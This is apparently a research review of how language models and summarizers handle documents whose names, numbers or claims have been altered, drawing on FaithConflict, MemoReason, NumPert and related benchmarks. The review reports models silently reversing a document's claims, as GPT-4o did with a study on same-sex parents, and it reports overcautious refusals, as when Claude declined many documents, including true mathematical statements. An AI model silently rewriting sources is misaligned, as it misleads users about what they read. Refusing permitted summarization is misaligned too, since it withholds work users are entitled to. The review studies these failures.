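| Lookahead decoding | 34.11 | 2.40 |
| CLIFF | 33.27 | 2.30 |
| Filtering | 33.49 | 1.91 |
| Altered documents, with CLIFF | 33.26 | 1.20 |

Lookahead decoding raised QuestEval scores on the original articles the most but barely changed the fall after substitution. Filtering raised the scores and reduced the fall. Song and colleagues conclude that consistency on ordinary documents is not strongly related to factual adaptiveness.

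CLIFF, which the paper cites, is weak evidence for this because it raised PEGASUS's QuestEval score by only 0.33 points on XSum and 0.01 on CNN/DM, leaving hardly any improvement to carry over. Training on altered documents is better evidence. Compared with CLIFF alone, it cut the probability drop on XSum from 0.727 to 0.132, while the QuestEval score on the original articles went from 33.27 to 33.26. A summarizer can therefore become much better at following a changed name without visibly improving on normal news.

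"Visible" here means visible to QuestEval, since no person rated these summaries for faithfulness. The only other comparison tested which summaries ChatGPT preferred. In *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) compared QuestEval with human judgments of single summaries and found a Pearson correlation of 0.49 on CNN/DM but only 0.07 on XSum. With 239 XSum summaries, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.20, so QuestEval scores may be unrelated to faithfulness on XSum, the dataset where Song and colleagues' results are clearest.

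Altered documents could make QuestEval even less reliable. Its question-answering component is a T5 model, the kind that kept answering "Germany" in the 2021 experiments. If it answers a question about an altered article with the old name, its answer will match an unfaithful summary that also uses the old name.

QuestEval's results for larger models are also confusing. Song and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of ChatGPT and found that its score fell less than PEGASUS's on all six XSum test sets, which they attribute to ChatGPT's size. But its score fell more than PEGASUS's on all six CNN/DM test sets.

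A related test uses real changes in the world and includes human judgments. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, collected BBC and CNN articles from 2020 to 2022 about politicians whose positions had changed since the models' training. When PEGASUS summarized a 2021 article that called Joe Biden president, it wrote "Vice President Joe Biden". Four of the researchers checked summaries of 150 articles from each source, with two people reading each one. The published percentages fit totals of 108 BBC and 127 CNN articles, which seem to be those on which both readers agreed.

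On the BBC articles, 61.1 percent of the summaries from PEGASUS trained on XSum had unsupported content, and 39.8 percent had outdated content. CLIFF reduced these rates to 41.7 and 25.0 percent. On the CNN articles, the share with unsupported content was higher with CLIFF, at 18.1 percent compared with 10.2, but this is a difference between 23 and 13 summaries and could be chance. Xiao and Carenini's span-copying method clearly raised the share on these articles, to 40.9 percent.

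These results partly support Song and colleagues, because methods designed to improve faithfulness did not do so reliably when the facts had changed. But they also cast doubt on the probability drop as a measure of faithfulness. CLIFF barely changed the drop for PEGASUS on XSum, from 0.734 to 0.727, yet human readers found about a third fewer unfaithful summaries when it was used on new BBC articles. Someone who looked only at the probabilities would have dismissed CLIFF even though it helped on those articles. However, the two tests used different articles and possibly different versions of CLIFF.

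### Clues left in the document

Replacing a name rarely removes everything that points to it. In one XSum article, police in the town of Kars arrested a Canadian woman over Facebook posts critical of President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Song and colleagues replaced "Turkey" with "Portballintrae", a village in Northern Ireland, so the article referred to Portballintrae's penal code. With ordinary training, filtering or CLIFF, BART still placed the case in Turkey. The summary produced with lookahead decoding described an arrest in Turkey for insulting the president of "the Portballintrae province". Only the version trained on altered documents placed the arrest in Portballintrae.

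"Turkey" is unfaithful by the strict standard, because the altered article never mentions it. But the summarizer may have inferred it from the article's mentions of Kars and Erdogan. A human reader would probably also conclude that "Portballintrae" was a mistake. The error therefore doesn't show that the summarizer ignored the document.

Clues left in an edited article can also lead a model to a name other than the original. When "London" became "Cherry Island" in an article about the sale of a shopping centre in Barking, three versions of BART placed the centre in Londonderry, which appeared in neither the original nor the edited article. The article's mention of a Northern Irish loan portfolio may explain the choice. A test that looked only for the old name would have missed this error.

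Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argue that such inconsistencies explain much of language models' apparent tendency to keep remembered answers when a passage contradicts them. One of their altered passages read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still named Washington as the capital. They then had ChatGPT write complete passages supporting false answers, with no details left over from the true ones. Models given only passages of this kind mostly followed them. Counting only cases where the model chose either the remembered answer or the false one, ChatGPT kept the remembered answer 3.7 percent of the time and GPT-4 8.9 percent.

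The new passages in this comparison are not only more coherent but also include evidence for the false answer. One states that Néma is the capital of France, cites the government's official website and adds that the royal palace is there. This extra evidence may have influenced the models' answers as much as the absence of contradictions did.

Results from questions with several source passages also show how much a model's tendency to give the original answer can depend on text that still supports it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports results for questions whose answers had not appeared in training, the easiest kind to override. The model gave the original answer 45.5 percent of the time when half of the passages were altered, and never when all of them were.

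The replacement can also introduce grammatical errors. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), a review, notes this problem and calls entity substitution the most popular way to test conflicting knowledge. When Longpre and colleagues swapped answers for others of the same type, human graders found 84 percent of the results grammatical, compared with 98 percent of the originals.

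The biographies avoid most of these difficulties. A French sprinter can be named Naoki Tsukahara, so the altered text does not contradict itself, and the article states the nationality that BART got wrong. BART's nationality errors are better evidence than the summary mentioning Turkey that training can override a document, although they concern only one kind of fact.

### Changing one fact under a fixed summary

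The source can also change while the summary stays the same. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, use this to detect omissions, which are hard to find because they leave nothing in the summary to check. They replace one fact in the source and measure how much less likely the summary becomes:

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood per token of the summary *S*, *X* is the source and *X*′ is the altered source. If the ferry item's 62 passengers become 80, "A ferry ran aground with 62 passengers aboard" should become much less likely, while "A ferry ran aground with dozens of passengers aboard" should hardly change. A small Δ therefore suggests that the summary leaves the fact out.

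They built 80 pairs of summaries from a collection of meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair included a specific fact, and the other replaced it with something vaguer, such as "a large share" for "nearly three quarters". The likelihoods came from four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The results are AUROC values, which give the chance that a randomly chosen summary without the fact looks more like an omission than a randomly chosen one with it, and guessing would score 0.5.

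| Change to the source | AUROC, range over four models |
|---|---|
| One replacement for the fact | 0.713–0.779 |
| Average over up to three replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
| Replacement meant for another example | 0.533–0.553 |
| Fact deleted | 0.731–0.787 |
| Unrelated text deleted | 0.493–0.527 |
| One replacement, minus the effect of harmless rewording | 0.591–0.624 |

The method responds to the right part of the source, since changes elsewhere have almost no effect. But much of the response is to wording, because a summary that repeats the source's phrase becomes less likely when that phrase changes, even if the meaning stays the same. After subtracting the effect of harmless rewording, Karkehabadi and colleagues got values of only 0.591 to 0.624, barely better than the 0.581 to 0.603 they got from the summary's likelihood under the unchanged source. The adjusted score doesn't average over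 several replacements, so the fair comparison is with the single replacement in the first row.

Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, so choosing a plausible false fact seems to add little. The method did best on quantities, with an AUROC of 0.888 for one of the models, though from only 20 pairs. This suggests that source substitution can handle numbers when someone controls how the source and summary express them. An automatic check found faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, including replacements inside other words, but excluding those pairs barely changed the results.

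COVERAGE-TRACE measures whether a summary includes a fact. Its tests did not use human ratings of faithfulness, but those of an older metric with a similar design did. For that metric, Xie and colleagues (2021) hid the parts of an article relevant to a summary's key words and measured how much the probability of those words fell. One summary said that "the American" had practised at Augusta on Monday, but the article named Tiger Woods without giving his nationality. Hiding the relevant text lowered the probability of "Monday" by 0.63 and of "Augusta" by 0.41, but of "American" by only 0.03.

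When whole sentences were hidden, the metric's correlation with human judgments of single summaries was 0.59 on CNN/DM and 0.24 on XSum, higher than QuestEval's on both. A drop in probability after the source is changed can therefore give some information about faithfulness, but on XSum, where unsupported content is most common, it explains only about 6 percent of the variation in human judgments.

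## Do current language models report altered facts as written?

The attack and the probability drop both require the probability of each token, which many commercial language models don't provide. Researchers can still alter the document, have such a model summarize it and check whether the summary reports the altered fact. The summary gives less information than the probabilities would, because it doesn't show whether the model came close to writing something else. But it is the text a user would receive, and the model writes all of it rather than continuing from a journalist's opening words.

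*Emergent Unfaithfulness* applies this method to 22 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at some stage of training) from eight families of language models. The newest is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Every checkpoint was less faithful to claims that conflicted with its training than to claims that agreed with it. This result is hard to apply to names and numbers because only 52 of the 940 claims in the test are ordinary facts.

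### One template, two claims

The test's dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template and differ only in one claim. In one pair, the first document reports a study concluding that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, while the second says they should sleep on their stomachs "for the deepest and safest sleep". The templates average 264 words, present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions, and repeat it in three places. The prompt asks only for a one-sentence summary.

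Another language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, compares each summary with its document and assigns one of eight labels. Two of them count as faithful: a plain report of the claim, and a report followed by a clearly separate disclaimer. The main score is the faithfulness gap:

gap = (% faithful, agreeable claims) − (% faithful, conflicting claims).

For GPT-4o, this is 20.5 percentage points (99.1 − 78.6). The next table gives the results for finished models, leaving out earlier training stages and the Aya Expanse family.

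| Model | Agreeable claims, % faithful | Conflicting claims, % faithful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 | 89.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 26.1 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 98.4 | 86.8 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 96.9 | 75.9 | 21.0 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 96.4 | 73.2 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 97.4 | 86.7 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 98.5 | 85.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 15.8 |
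| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 32.3 |

An early checkpoint of Tulu-3 8B, trained without safety data, has the smallest gap, at 3.8 points. Even this gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the checkpoint was faithful only to the agreeable version in 70 pairs and only to the conflicting version in 35.

The automatic labels seem reliable, but they have been checked on only one model's outputs. Five people labelled 100 of those outputs, and their majority agreed with Qwen every time on whether the summary was faithful.

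A bigger problem is that the labels can count attribution as unfaithful. The judge's instructions treat phrases such as "according to the document" as hedging, which counts as a failure. A summary that read "According to the document, infants should sleep on their stomachs" could therefore fail, although a careful journalist might write exactly that. The same rule applies to claims that models agree with, so it widens the gap only if models attribute claims to the source more often when they disagree with them, which they probably do.

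### Larger models and later training

In all five families with more than one size, the finished larger model has the wider gap. Longpre and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that larger T5 models gave the remembered answer more often. FaithConflict suggests that a larger model holds stronger beliefs and detects conflicts more reliably.

Size alone doesn't produce the gap, though. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 was slightly more faithful than the 8-billion-parameter version, with a gap of 4.2 points compared with 6.3. Direct preference optimization, the next stage, raised the larger model's gap more, to 31.2 points, compared with 26.1 for the smaller model.

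The paper attributes the problem to "alignment training" in its subtitle, and a controlled experiment supports part of this. The researchers trained models from Llama 3.1 8B with and without safety-related examples. After preference optimization, removing these examples reduced the gap on unsafe documents from 40.4 to 32.9 points but increased it from 20.8 to 25.0 points on documents about facts and mathematics. Safety training therefore explains some of the unfaithfulness to dangerous or offensive claims, but not the unfaithfulness to harmless ones.

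### Harmless falsehoods

The factual counterfactuals category is the closest to replacing a name or number. In one pair, the Earth orbits the Sun in one document and the Sun orbits the Earth in the other. A summary that repeated the second claim would harm nobody. The mathematics categories are also relevant because many of their pairs differ only in a number. For example, one document correctly gives the integral of *x*² from 1 to 4 as 21, and the other gives it as 5.

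The next table separates these from the other categories. It gives the percentage of conflicting claims that eight finished models reported faithfully.

| Model | Facts (52) | Mathematics (196) | Health and science misinformation (104) | Social stereotypes (282) | Contested questions (306) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2 | 69.9 | 60.6 | 53.9 | 91.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 55.8 | 82.1 | 44.2 | 31.2 | 94.4 |
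| OLMo-3 7B | 86.5 | 81.6 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 97.1 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 57.7 | 75.5 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 88.5 | 78.1 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 76.9 | 68.1 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 97.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 64.3 | 87.5 | 25.2 | 98.4 |

Llama 3.1 70B misreported more than half of the harmless false facts, and did worse on them than on misinformation or stereotypes. Claude and OLMo-3 32B also did worse on facts than on misinformation. The model's confidence that a claim is false seems to matter more than whether the claim is dangerous, since all eight models did well on contested political, moral and scientific questions.

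*Emergent Unfaithfulness* doesn't give the faithfulness gap for facts alone, but GPT-4o's can be estimated from other figures. GPT-4o misreported only one of the 248 agreeable claims about facts and mathematics, and it reported 38 of the 52 false facts (73.1 percent) faithfully. Its gap for facts must therefore be about 27 points, or about 25 if the one misreported claim was about a fact. Either is wider than its overall gap of 20.5. With only 52 documents, the sampling margin on the 73.1 percent is about 12 points either way, so small differences between models in this column mean little.

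Model size doesn't have a consistent effect on faithfulness to false facts. Among finished models, faithfulness fell from 86.5 to 57.7 percent between the smaller and larger versions of OLMo-3 and from 67.3 to 55.8 percent for Tulu-3, but rose from 78.8 to 88.5 percent for Gemma-3.

Models may be unfaithful partly because training rewards true answers. The researchers tested Tulu-3's reward model, a network that scores candidate answers, on pairs of answers made from templates. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97 percent of pairs on contested questions and 79 percent on unsafe claims, but only 23 percent on false facts. A model trained to maximize these scores would learn to write that the Earth orbits the Sun, whatever the document stated. Consistent with this, Tulu-3 8B reported 94.2 percent of the false facts faithfully after supervised fine-tuning, but 67.3 percent at the end of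 its training.

These facts are much better known than most names and numbers in the news. A model can check an integral by working it out, and the Earth's orbit appears many times in its training data, but it has no independent way to check how many passengers were aboard a ferry near Kelby. The results show what happens when a document contradicts something a model can work out or has learned well, which is rare in ordinary summarization.

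### Refusing, disclaiming and reversing

A single faithfulness rate doesn't show how widely models' responses differ in what they tell the reader. A model can refuse to summarize the document, which leaves the reader uninformed but not misled. It can report the claim and add a note that the claim is wrong. Or it can reverse the claim without notice, as GPT-4o did with a document claiming that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children. Its summary said the study had found "no evidence" of such harm, which would mislead a reader about the study's conclusion.

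On the 386 documents with unsafe claims, which cover misinformation and stereotypes, the models failed in different ways. Claude refused 46.6 percent of the time and silently reversed only 1.3 percent of the claims, while GPT-4o refused 1.3 percent of the time and reversed 14.5 percent. Tulu-3 70B never refused, but its reversal rate rose from 6.2 percent before preference optimization to 46.9 percent after. Gemma-3 27B added a separate disclaimer to 24.4 percent of its summaries, which counted as faithful.

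Claude's gap, the widest in the study, is therefore largely due to refusals. It refused to summarize 19.4 percent of all the conflicting documents. Of those it did summarize, it reported about 83 percent faithfully, compared with 79 percent for GPT-4o. This comparison favours Claude somewhat, because it might have misreported many of the documents it refused. But anyone who cares mainly about being misled would reverse the two models' ranking in the headline figures.

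The results also depend on the line between a disclaimer and a correction. The judge should call a summary faithful if it reports the claim and adds a bracketed note that the claim contradicts established science, but unfaithful if it reports the claim and continues with "However, the correct value is 0.14". In both cases, the reader learns what the document claims and that the claim is wrong. On false facts and mathematics, 23.4 percent of Claude's summaries contained such a correction. Counting these as faithful would raise Claude's faithfulness rate on those documents from about 66 to 90 percent.

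More explicit instructions help some models a great deal. When the prompt asked for only what the document stated, with no outside knowledge or judgment, GPT-4o's faithfulness to false facts rose from 73.1 to 96.2 percent, and its overall gap shrank from 20.5 to 3.6 points. Much of its unfaithfulness under the plain prompt may come from an unclear request, since "summarize" doesn't specify how to handle an obvious falsehood. But even with the stricter prompt, GPT-4o sometimes reversed a claim. For example, when a document stated that nuclear radiation always kills immediately at any dose, the summary reported that experts had found evidence refuting this.

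Other models gained less. Claude stayed at 73.1 percent on false facts, and Gemma-3 12B became less faithful overall. Gemma had been adding disclaimers to many stereotypes, and the new prompt forbade them. Its faithfulness on those documents fell from 86.9 to 60.6 percent.

Training can also reduce the problem. When the researchers repeated Tulu-3 8B's preference optimization with pairs in which the better answer was a faithful summary of a conflicting document, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't measure whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable.

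### Suspicious documents

Asking models to reason before summarizing widened the gap in faithfulness between agreeable and conflicting claims for 17 of the 22 checkpoints and narrowed it for the other five. Llama 3.1 70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude's gap barely changed, but its faithfulness fell sharply for both kinds of claim, to 10.3 percent for conflicting claims and 42.4 percent for agreeable ones. On facts and mathematics, Claude faithfully reported only about one in ten true claims.

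Protecting readers from falsehood can't explain why a model would refuse to repeat true statements about algebra. Claude's written reasoning often treated the documents, correctly, as fabricated. The templates describe a huge international study, give no data, and end with a conclusion such as the value of an integral. The researchers chose this official style to avoid suspicion, but it seems to have had the opposite effect on a model that stops to think about it. Some of the unfaithfulness with reasoning may therefore reflect doubts about the document as a whole.

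Silent reversal seems to be much rarer with real, informal posts than with FaithConflict's templates. The researchers also had seven models summarize 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, and only two of 4,592 outputs silently reversed a claim. Under the plain prompt, between 37 and 46 percent of each model's summaries were unfaithful. Most of the failures were hedges. Reasoning first also lowered the average rate of unfaithful summaries on these posts, from 40.9 to 30.5 percent. The posts have no truthful counterparts, so nobody knows how often the models would have hedged even if the claims had been true.

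### Replaced names in question answering

Some of the best recent evidence on ordinary names and numbers comes from question answering. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions. They made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing its people, places, companies, dates and quantities. Nine models answered the same questions about the real and fictitious versions.

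Their method avoids several faults of earlier substitution tests. They replaced every name, not just one, and softened descriptions that would still identify the original, such as "the greatest sprinter". This prevents contradictions like the one that arose when "Portballintrae" replaced "Turkey" in an article that still mentioned Erdogan. Rules also keep the numbers consistent, so if a text reports 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 killed, the replacements must add up too. Each text took about two hours, and people had to change almost half of the questions and answers that a language model drafted.

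All nine models were slightly less accurate on the fictitious texts than on the real ones, with drops of 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent. The drop of up to 15.7 percent reported in the paper's abstract is for one small model on one type of question. Accuracy fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions whose answer was stated in the text and changed with the replacement, which is the task closest to copying a name into a summary.

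Only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about the fictitious texts matched the answer for the original text. This share could be low simply because invented names don't lead a model to recall the real ones. Tighidet and colleagues therefore tested four models on another version that kept the real names and replaced only numbers and dates. The share of wrong answers that matched the original answer was still only 2.0 to 3.2 percent.

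This result is very different from that of the T5 model, which kept answering "Germany" when the passage named Taiwan. Better models may explain the change, but the questions also differ. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that their model had already answered correctly, and many of those answers were well known. A Wikipedia introduction contains dozens of dates and figures that even a large model may not remember.

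It is also uncertain whether memory causes the drop in accuracy. For OLMo-3 7B-Think, texts whose names appeared more often in the training data didn't show a larger drop (the correlation was −0.10, with an interval that includes zero). Accuracy may instead drop because invented names are harder to keep track of than familiar ones.

Three finished models have results on both this test and FaithConflict. Claude has the largest drop in both, followed by OLMo-3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, so this is no evidence that the tests measure the same thing.

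### Altered numbers in fact-checking

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, changed the number in a claim, left the evidence unchanged, and had models decide whether the evidence supported the claim. This task is closer to checking a finished summary than to writing one, but it tests whether models notice that two numbers differ.

The researchers used real claims from fact-checking sites and altered those that were true. With no examples in the prompt, the models rejected 79 to 97 percent of claims in which a random number of the same length replaced the original. The models did worse when the researchers raised a number by 10 percent and wrote it in words, rejecting between 56 percent (DeepSeek-R1 without its reasoning mode) and 86 percent (GPT-5) of those claims.

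Aarnes and Setty attribute the differences between models on these claims to how well each model handles numbers written as words. The small size of the change is at least as likely a cause. In one of their examples, a claim gave $330,000, 10 percent more than the $300,000 in the evidence, and the model treated the difference as a minor discrepancy. They didn't test a 10 percent change written in digits, which would separate the two explanations.

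A high rejection rate doesn't always mean careful reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning rejected 90 percent of the random numbers but accepted only 72 percent of the original true claims. Llama 3.3 70B did better on both, at 91 and 87 percent. Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt made Qwen3-32B with reasoning stricter in general. Its rejection rate for the 10 percent changes rose from 78 to 90 percent, but its acceptance rate for the true claims fell from 86 to 71 percent.

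The paper's headline figure, a drop in accuracy of up to 62 percent, comes from claims in which the researchers replaced the digits with "#" signs, not from claims with swapped numbers. Models often filled in the missing number from the evidence and accepted the claim, which many people would call incomplete rather than false.

### Counterfactual passages

The FaithEval benchmark includes questions about passages that contradict common knowledge, and the correct answer is the one the passage supports. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on these questions for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered 66 to 67 percent correctly when the prompt asked them to attribute their answers to the passage. The best earlier training method reached 80 percent.

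They then trained the models to prefer answers that reuse the passage's wording, which raised accuracy to between 89 and 93 percent. The training used only 365 examples, but 241 of those came from FaithEval. Although they removed these from the test, the models had still been trained on the same kind of question, which most of the competing methods had not. The gain extended to ConFiQA, another set of counterfactual questions, where the trained version of Llama 3 8B scored 84 to 87 percent on two of the three parts and 81 percent on the other, compared with 37 to 53 percent for the attribution prompt.

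These small models are far behind the current leaders, so their scores don't show how the leaders would score. They do show that a model's tendency to follow a false passage can change, because a few hundred examples shifted it by more than most models differ from each other.

### Do these scores match human ratings of ordinary summaries?

No study seems to have compared models' scores on altered documents with human ratings of their ordinary summaries. Two public rankings could supply part of such a comparison. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a leaderboard on which every model summarizes the same texts. A classifier estimates whether the text supports each summary, and Vectara ranks the models by the share of summaries it classifies as unsupported. The second ranking, FaithJudge, has a general language model judge each summary, and gives it other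 summaries of the same passage with the errors that FaithBench's human annotators marked.

Automatic judges agree with people more on some summaries than on others. Bao and colleagues found that the best detectors they tested were right only about half the time on FaithBench, which contains only difficult passages, so the detectors should do better on ordinary ones. FaithJudge's worked examples are meant to bring its verdicts closer to the human labels, but they exist only for passages that people have already annotated.

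GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 appear in both FaithBench and FaithConflict, but the two tests use different versions of Claude. That is too few shared models to establish a positive or negative correlation between the results. In a proper comparison, the same 15 or 20 models would summarize both ordinary and altered documents, and people would judge all the summaries without knowing which model wrote each one.

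FaithConflict contains a rough substitute, because its agreeable documents contain no conflicting claims. Across the 22 checkpoints, the published faithfulness rates for agreeable and conflicting claims correlate at only 0.21. Claude and GPT-4o are among the most faithful on agreeable claims, but Claude is among the least faithful on conflicting ones. However, the agreeable documents are so easy that they don't separate the models well, with all rates between 94.5 and 99.3 percent. Each summary is one sentence about a claim that appears three times, so a model has little chance to mix up names and numbers as it might in an ordinary summary.

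Copying from the source could improve both scores on counterfactual tests and human judgments of faithfulness, as it may have done for FRSUM. Long and colleagues examined six models' answers to 839 questions about supplied passages. Human annotators had marked every unsupported word in the answers, and the models that copied more from the passage tended to have fewer of them. Training a model to copy also made it follow counterfactual passages. But the comparison covers only six models, and the annotated answers and the counterfactual tests came from different models.

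### When should a model follow the document?

A model is right to repeat a document's false claims when the user wants to know what the document says. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* gives the example of a clinical note, where a patient's symptoms should stay as reported even if they conflict with medical knowledge. A lawyer summarizing the other side's argument and an editor looking for mistakes also need the errors left in, because a silent correction would hide them.

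A model also can't reliably determine whether a surprising claim is false. When PEGASUS wrote "Vice President Joe Biden" in its summary of an article that called him president, it replaced a correct title with an outdated one. A claim that contradicts a model's training data may be an error, a lie or a recent development, and the document alone may not show which. Readers can often check the claim elsewhere, but only if the summary includes it.

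Someone who asks whether to drink bleach wants advice, and a web page recommending it shouldn't determine the answer. FaithConflict excludes such questions from its argument. Many real requests fall between asking for advice and asking what a document says. A parent who pastes in an article on infant sleep and asks for a summary probably intends to act on it, and a faithful summary with no warning could do harm.

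A summary that flags a suspected error serves most of these readers. Suppose the ferry item gave the number of passengers as 62,000. A summary that repeats the figure is faithful but passes on an obvious mistake. One that changes it to 62 may well be right, but the reader can't tell that the model guessed. If the model instead writes "The article gives the number of passengers as 62,000, which is probably an error," the reader learns what the source contains and why to doubt it.

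Under the strict standard, that last clause is unfaithful because nothing in the article supports it. FaithConflict avoids this by requiring the disclaimer to be separate from the summary, so readers can tell which words describe the source and which come from the model. If a program reads the output, the warning can go in a separate field. A test that forbids every addition, as the stricter prompt that made Gemma-3 12B less faithful did, would penalize a model for telling the reader about the problem.
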